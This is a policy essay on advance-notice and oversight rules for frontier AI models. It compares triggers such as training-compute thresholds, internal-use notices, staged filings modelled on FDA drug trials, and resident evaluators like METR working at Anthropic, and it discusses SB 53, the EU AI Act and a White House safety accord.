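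At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this before the law took effect, objecting that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Cal OES doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell from official figures how many reports the law has produced.

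SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the frontier threshold, though it encourages them to, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, so this exception now covers some of the best models in the world.

The state can correct that. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this, both of which matter for an early notice duty. However, the department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, before the hack and six months before Anthropic disclosed its compute. If it relies on those comments, its first recommendation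 could be to keep a threshold that many leading models no longer reach.

In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 whose 13 writers include Scott Singer and Marta Ziosi. It describes the law mainly as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. According to the guide, the choices that will shape the law for years include how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports by importance. It also concludes that California needs better means of evaluating models. An office without a good way to sort reports of past incidents would struggle more with forecasts. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, which suggests that few people have the right expertise.

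Eight days later the state recommended much stronger powers, including independent testing at every stage from training to deployment and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would still have to pass these proposals. Like ARI's proposed emergency power, the shutdown power would work much better if the state also got notice of internal use.

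### When the evaluator misses its deadline

A legislature that gives an office a fixed time to examine a model also has to decide what happens if the office doesn't finish. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, CAISI would test the most capable models before release but could not block their release. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

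Khan objects that this requirement is weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded. In the earlier example, an office can test two models a month and five developers plan releases for June, so a 30-day deadline would let three models go out untested. A developer with worrying results would have the most reason to file in the busiest month, though rivals' launches might easily coincide without anyone planning it.

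As an alternative, Khan suggests a limited extension. One extra month would let the office test four of the five models, but it would delay up to three releases. Officials could delay fewer releases by using the extension only for models that looked dangerous.

OpenAI's rule has a reasonable purpose. If an agency's missed deadline blocked a model's release, an underfunded or politically hostile agency could stop the release by doing nothing. That is a serious concern while the American centre has so little money and independence. Merger law similarly lets a deal proceed if the government doesn't act in time, but a second request for documents pauses the waiting period, and the government can still sue after the deal closes.

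An AI law could borrow the first of these safeguards by starting the review period only when evaluators have working access to the model. Otherwise, a developer could use up most of the month by answering questions slowly. The government can still act on a hosted model after launch, but not on weights that people have downloaded. A fair rule would therefore let a hosted service launch when the deadline passed, but give officials an extension before weights are published.

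A notice is still useful after a missed deadline, because officials know which model is coming and when. They can warn hospitals and software companies even if they haven't run any tests. But the developer loses its main reason to cooperate with the evaluators, since it can simply wait.

### Leaks, redactions and sharing

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public-records law, and the HSR Act exempts merger filings from the federal public-records law. A federal AI notice law would need a similar clause. Without one, the agency would have to justify withholding notices each time someone requested them, under the general exemption for confidential business information.

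Such exemptions don't prevent theft. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system that companies use to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission later accused them and a group of traders of making at least $4.1 million by trading on unpublished earnings figures. An AI developer's launch date could also be worth a lot to traders, now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded.

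An intrusion in January 2024 is an even closer comparison. Hackers got into an online system where American chemical plants had filed their security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the system, found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen the files. The files were still in the system even though Congress had let the chemical security programme lapse six months earlier.

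The safest response is to collect less. Belfield's list for a pre-training notice includes where the computers are and how the company protects them. The notice could instead state which security standard the site meets and who checked it, and leave the detailed plans with the developer. Under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules are useful, but "adequate" is vague. A portal secure enough for a two-page incident summary may be far too weak for the location of the country's most valuable model weights.

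Companies can also withhold too much from the public. Khan points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would write its own public report and decide what to redact on grounds of security or trade secrecy, which are broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan proposes that the developer file a full copy with a regulator and that someone independent rule on disputed redactions.

Confidentiality rules can also keep information from officials who could use it. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of internal use, although these assessments are perhaps the most likely to contain information that matters for national security. A warning that stays in an Illinois agency doesn't help the federal officials who would have to respond. Article 78(5) of the EU Act is better because it lets European authorities share confidential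 information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. But each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, so it makes sense to share only the few notices that call for action.

### What the public loses

Some people object to any secret notice because the public then can't check either the company or the government. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 after comparing the company's published safety framework with its launch of GPT-5.3 Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI didn't appear to have added the safeguards against misalignment that it had promised in the framework. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The group couldn't have made this comparison if OpenAI had filed the framework in confidence.

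Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about the Hugging Face hack. Some of the most useful questions about it came from academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, all working from public facts. An office with a few specialists is unlikely to think of everything these people would.

The government may also have reasons to keep quiet. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results. But the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so it may still have been free to publish on foreign models, or any order may have come later. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the centre found nothing wrong with an American model or found many problems and didn't disclose them.

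Much of this conflict goes away with time, because a launch date is no longer secret after the launch. A law could require the authority to publish, on release day, when the developer filed its notice, when officials replied and whether they finished their tests. Models that never leave the company would need a fixed publication date instead, perhaps a year after filing. Publishing anonymous totals sooner wouldn't protect companies much. If only one of five frontier developers filed a notice in March, readers could probably guess which one.

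### Foreign developers and published weights

Each trigger also depends on how much power the authority has over the developer. A foreign company that wants to sell access to its model has to deal with the government of the country where its customers live. The EU, for example, applies its AI Act to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Officials can see the release, but they would struggle to check what the company told them about training or internal use in its home country.

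A developer might also move its training abroad. It would then escape a duty that covered only data centres inside the country, but not one that covered the company and its subsidiaries wherever they rented computers. Officials would still find it harder to check the developer's figures, because a foreign cloud company would not have to answer their questions.

| Situation | Triggers that still work | Main weakness |
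|---|---|---|
| Foreign company sells access to its model | Release, or a compute threshold as a condition of sale | Nobody can easily check its account of training |
| Foreign company publishes weights | Usually none | It may have no local business to lose |
| Domestic company trains abroad | Start of training, compute threshold and internal use, if the law follows the company | Foreign data centres may refuse inspection |
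| Foreign company buys domestic chips | Transfer of the chips, reported by the seller | The chips may change hands again |
| Domestic company adapts foreign weights | Added compute, internal use and release | The original training stays unreported |

Models whose weights are published abroad are the largest gap. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimates that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. The American centre can download and test a Chinese model, as it did with GLM-5.2, but everyone else can do so on the same day.

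Incident reports can't make up for the missing notice either. Khan points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights can't observe what people do with them, so it has little to report. Advance notice therefore matters more for domestic developers that publish weights, because it may be the last useful information officials get from them.

Notices about closed models at home may give the best warning of foreign models. If the invented model is among the best in the world and the gap stays at three months, somebody may publish weights of similar ability around day 300. A notice on day 180 would then give software companies 120 days to fix the flaws that such a model could find, even if the foreign developer never filed anything. This estimate is rough because the three-month gap is for general ability, and the gap in hacking could be shorter or longer. If officials held every closed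 release for a 30-day review, a third of the three-month lead would be gone before most defenders could use the model. A notice filed while the developer prepares its launch would not delay them.

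## Several notices in sequence, or evaluators on site, instead of one trigger

A single notice comes either early, when the developer can only forecast what the model will do, or late, when staff already use it. Some proposals avoid this choice by having the developer file several times, adding detail as it learns more, or let outside evaluators work inside the company so that officials depend less on filings.

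### Three filings, and the example of drug trials

On the invented timeline, the developer would file a short training notice by day −30, giving the training dates, compute and data, and the security standard of its data centre. By day 104, the day before ten researchers outside the evaluation team first get the model, it would file a use notice with test results and a list of the systems the model may change. By day 180 it would file a release notice describing its safeguards, the form of the release and what outside testers found. Each filing could refer to the one before, so officials would mostly read what had changed.

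American drug law has worked in roughly this way for decades. A company can test a new compound on animals without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before it gives the drug to people, it must file the animal results, its manufacturing methods and a plan for the trial, and then wait 30 days. If the FDA doesn't object, the trial can begin. If the FDA sees an unreasonable risk, it can put the trial on hold.

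The company keeps filing during the trials. It submits the plan for each new trial before starting it, and reports unexpected serious side effects within 15 days, or seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. To sell the drug, it must submit a much larger application and wait for approval, which takes about a year in a standard review.

Most drugs that enter human trials never go on sale, but the FDA filings on them are still worthwhile because volunteers take the drugs. The same reasoning supports requiring notice before a model is used internally, even if the developer may never release it.

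Drug law offers less support for the training notice, since a chemist doesn't have to file anything before making a new compound in the laboratory. The main reason to treat AI differently is theft. A thief can run a stolen model straight away, while a stolen sample of an untested drug is rarely much use.

The 30-day wait is also hard to copy. If the developer had to file 30 days before day 105, the notice would be due on day 75, during pretraining, and could not include results from the finished model. If it filed on day 104 and then waited, the researchers would start on day 134 instead. That delay is a third of the time this model spent in pretraining, whereas a drug spends years in trials. A staged notice duty could omit the wait, but officials would then have only a day to respond before the first researchers got access.

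The European Union already has a sequence of filings, but with a long gap in the middle that a use notice would fill. For a developer's first covered model, the Article 52 notice would be due by day −46. Under the code of practice, the developer would settle its safety framework within four weeks of that notice, by day −18, and give it to the AI Office within five business days. The detailed report on the model is due when the model reaches the market on day 210. So for more than seven months, including all of the training and the first 90 days of internal use, the developer has no scheduled filing to make about this model unless something goes wrong.

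### Evaluators with continuous access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Because the evaluators would be there every day, they wouldn't need to know in advance when an important step would happen.

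METR had already tried a less continuous arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models from 16 February to 16 March. A fixed window avoids arguments about when internal use begins, but a model that staff first used on 17 March would have had to wait for the next exercise.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, also relies on outsiders. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.) According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.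 The accord creates no new legal requirements.

It had no deadlines either until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so one could sign a contract in December and report after the company's next model had been in use for months.

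The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. One company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, another could hire an unconnected firm and let it work without restrictions, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does lack these definitions.

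Anthropic has gone further than the accord asks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are better than those of a review that METR published five days after the announcement but had agreed to earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked that review's publication,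 though it made no redactions.

Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Federal examiners work year-round at the largest American banks, many of them in the banks' offices. They are government employees with a legal right to see the banks' records, and their agencies can order a bank to change what it does.

| Arrangement | Basis | Who does the checking | Who receives the findings |
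|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor that each company chooses, not necessarily on site | A committee of the company's board |
| Anthropic and METR | Voluntary | Six METR employees on site | The public, after redactions |
| Bank supervision | Law | Government examiners | The government, in confidence |

The last column shows the biggest difference for an authority that wants warning. Examiners already work for the body that needs to know, while METR gets its access through an agreement with Anthropic that gives officials no right to what METR sees. In November, for example, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report or the missing information, because it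 could help other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the White House's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents. A law for resident evaluators would have to settle whether the evaluators could report an incident themselves, to which office, and whether the company could see or edit the report first.

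### What evaluators saw that the public did not

Some evidence suggests that close access produces better information. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the confidential version, which METR read, and thought the overall figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

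METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official who read only the public report would have seen less reason for concern.

That doesn't prove that evaluators need to be on site. METR calculated the 1.97 from a document, so a competent official with the same unredacted document could have done it too. Being on site should matter more for things that nobody writes in a report, such as staff giving a model new permissions.

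Evaluators on site may still not hear about an important project. In 2012, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on complex credit trades while dozens of federal examiners were assigned to the bank. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had not given the examiners important information about the trades. A company that hosts evaluators should therefore also have to tell them before it starts a large training run or widens access to a model.

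### The invented model under every trigger

The table below uses the invented model's original figures of 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days on 100,000 chips. At that rate, the running total passes 10^26 on day 29. The table assumes that the duties to notify before access, release and transfer apply to every large developer's models above 10^25 FLOP, and that the other duties keep the limits described earlier.

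Each of the last two columns changes one fact. In one, the developer uses only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 27,000 chips for the same 90 days. In the other, it keeps the larger model for its own staff and never releases it.

| Trigger | Latest filing day | Warning before internal use (day 120) | Warning before release (day 210) | If the total is 8 × 10^25 | If there is no release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
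| Order for a cluster of 10^20 operations a second | −300 | 420 days | 510 days | Not due | Due |
| Article 52, once the developer knows it will pass 10^25 | −46 | 166 days | 256 days | Due | Disputed |
| 30 days before a run above 10^26 | −30 | 150 days | 240 days | Not due | Due |
| Two weeks after the total passes 10^26 | 43 | 77 days | 167 days | Not due | Due |
| Before access outside the evaluation team | 104 | 16 days | 106 days | Due | Due |
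| 30 days before release | 180 | None (60 days late) | 30 days | Due | Not due |
| California's quarterly summary | 206 | None (86 days late) | 4 days | Not due | Due |
| California's release report | 210 | None (90 days late) | None | Not due | Not due |
| 30 days before a transfer of weights | 370 | None (250 days late) | None (160 days late) | Due | Due if the sale goes ahead |

A longer lead time before release would do little to give advance notice of internal use. Earlier drafts of the June 2026 order had set 90 days of early access instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Notice given 90 days before the public release would come on day 120, the day staff start to rely on the model.

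With 8 × 10^25 FLOP, five of the nine notices are no longer required. The smaller cluster has about a quarter of the computing power that would have required a report, and none of the duties tied to 10^26 FLOP apply. If an American law also used the 10^26 definition for its access, release and transfer notices, only the European notice would remain. Adding more triggers with the same threshold doesn't add much protection against a capable model just below it.

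If the developer never releases the larger model, the two release duties disappear and the European one becomes doubtful. If both facts change at once, the notice before access is the only one that is certain to arrive. (The sale of the weights might still require one, if it happens.)

The three staged notices do well in these tests if they all apply above 10^25 FLOP. The developer files on days −30, 104 and 180 for both the original model and the smaller one. Without a release, the authority still gets the training and use notices.

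Resident evaluators do not rely on filing dates. If they can read planning documents, they might learn of the run when managers approve it on day −60, regardless of how much compute it uses or whether the release is cancelled. But they help only at companies that have them, and the accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer.

### Filings that nobody reads closely

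Three filings for each model could easily become routine. If about three new models a month pass 10^25 FLOP, as Kumar and Manning's forecast implies, an office would receive around nine notices a month, plus updates. Developers would soon write them from a template. Officials who had read forty harmless notices might skim the next one, and the people who wrote it would probably expect that.

Unlike a single notice, a sequence lets officials check a developer's forecasts against later results. If a developer predicts a score of 40 on a hacking test in its training notice and then reports 62 in its use notice, it understood its model less well than it thought. After four or five models, officials would know whose forecasts usually come out too low. They could also give full attention only to filings where a result was far from the forecast or a permission had changed.

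A sequence of notices works only if the forms ask for numbers that officials can compare. Three rounds of general assurances would be worse than one, because a long file can make a model look well examined when nobody has examined it.

### Evaluators and their hosts

The objection to resident evaluators is that they may come to see things as their hosts do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its bank supervisors had missed so much. Beim's report described a culture of deference to the banks. One person interviewed had seen new examiners begin to side with their bank within three weeks, although they were government employees with legal powers.

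Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

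The last point is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. METR's recent work is some evidence that social ties have not compromised it. It published the view that its host's models may have crossed a warning threshold, and it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. A captured evaluator would probably have done neither. But the relationship was new and many people were watching, and the danger Beim described comes from familiarity.

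Anthropic's June framework for legislation lists several possible safeguards. An industry-wide fund could pay evaluators, so that none depended on one developer's money. Evaluators could have to wait before taking a job at a company they had reviewed. A government agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign those with good ratings to developers, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Anthropic would also let evaluators publish their concerns freely, apart from confidential information. It admits that there isn't yet a mature supply of independent evaluators, and random assignment would make little difference if only two or three organisations could do the work.

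Secrets can also leak from evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, they probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, an organisation with deep access to several frontier developers would be a more attractive target than a single form filed with a government.

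### What each design costs

The filings are cheap for the developer, and most of the burden falls on the office that has to read them. Even at a high estimate of $50,000 each, three filings would cost $150,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the $210 million of computing in the hypothetical run.

On-site evaluators cost far more than notices. A team of six would cost $3 million a year if each person cost $500,000 in salary, equipment and security. Teams at five developers would cost $15 million, about as much as the American testing centre's whole funding for the year. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months for all its projects, so the money can be found, but donors may not keep paying for work that a law requires. One possible answer is to charge developers, as the FDA charges drug companies. Its fees include more than $4 million for a typical application to sell a new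 drug, and the companies that pay them don't choose their reviewer.

A frontier developer could afford either design, but a smaller company might not, and Desai warns that expensive audits could shut small firms out. That is a reason to require on-site evaluators only at the few largest developers and to ask the others to file notices.

Sequential notices and on-site evaluators can also support each other. The use notice is the most valuable filing for a model that never leaves the company, but it is also the easiest to omit, because the breach is invisible to outsiders, though not to a resident evaluator. If the law required evaluators to tell the authority within a day whenever staff got access to a model without a notice on file, the developer would have a strong reason to file. These reports would take evaluators much less time than a full risk assessment and would reveal few trade secrets.

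### What a trial should measure

A trial of staged notices should count what officials do because of each filing: tests they book, questions that lead a developer to change something, and warnings they send to defenders. The law could drop the training notice if it almost never leads to action that the use notice wouldn't have prompted in time. The trial should also record the hours each filing takes officials and developers, and how far the forecasts were from the results.

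To test whether reviewers still read notices closely, a cooperating developer could occasionally file one with a planted mistake, such as a compute total that doesn't fit the number of chips. The authority's managers would know about the mistake, but the reviewers wouldn't. If reviewers caught nine out of ten planted mistakes in the first three months and four out of ten a year later, that would be clear evidence that they were reading less closely.

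The most useful measure for resident evaluators is how long they take to learn that staff have started using a model or that a security incident has occurred. The trial should record when each event happened and when the evaluators learned of it. It should also separate what the evaluators found themselves from what the company told them, and track how much of their evidence the company removed and how much reached a government.

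Closeness is harder to measure, but a trial could give the same evidence to a team that has spent a year at the company and to a new team. If the resident team consistently rated the risks lower, it might be because they understood the company better, so a third group would have to judge each team's reasons. One year of results would provide little evidence because there are so few developers and evaluators. Both trials could start soon, because the six companies have already promised to let outsiders in and will know the dates of their next training runs well before any legislature votes.
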